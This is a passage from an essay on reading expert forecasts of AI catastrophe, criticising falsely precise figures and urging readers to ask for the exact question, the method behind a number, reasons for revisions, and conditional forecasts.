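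Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% is falsely precise. It is less than one percentage point above 99%, but it implies that survival is a hundred times less likely, and no available evidence could distinguish the two. The supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book denies that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident and calls that "an insane degree of confidence". Alexander is right that superforecasters' extra digits are informative on questions that resolve, but Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. For an estimate like that, a range of 1% to 10% is more informative than 5.1%.

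### What to ask for

Before relying on a figure, a user should ask for the exact question, including the outcome and the deadline. In the supplement's collection of expert opinions, these are often missing or unexpected. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gives a 50% chance of doom over "an undefined time period". Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind said 20%, but the interviewer had asked about the chance of Krakovna personally dying from AI before 2100, which could happen without human extinction.

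The user should also find out how the forecaster reached the number. Krakovna's answer was "off the top of my head", so it would be unfair to treat it like the result of a month's work. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. A table with one box per expert would have to leave out either the range or the warning. If the forecaster had already seen other people's estimates, the user needs to know which ones, and what the forecaster would have said without them.

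Changes in an estimate also need an explanation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier. His odds of doom had therefore risen at least sixteenfold, from about 1:4 to more than 4:1. Anyone using his estimate should ask what evidence he had seen that was sixteen times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't, or whether he had come to think the earlier number was a mistake.

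Decision-makers benefit most from asking forecasters for a pair of conditional forecasts, such as the risk without a licensing law and with one, and the reasons for the difference. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20% without the law and 19.9% with it gives a government less reason to pass it than one who says 2% and 1%.
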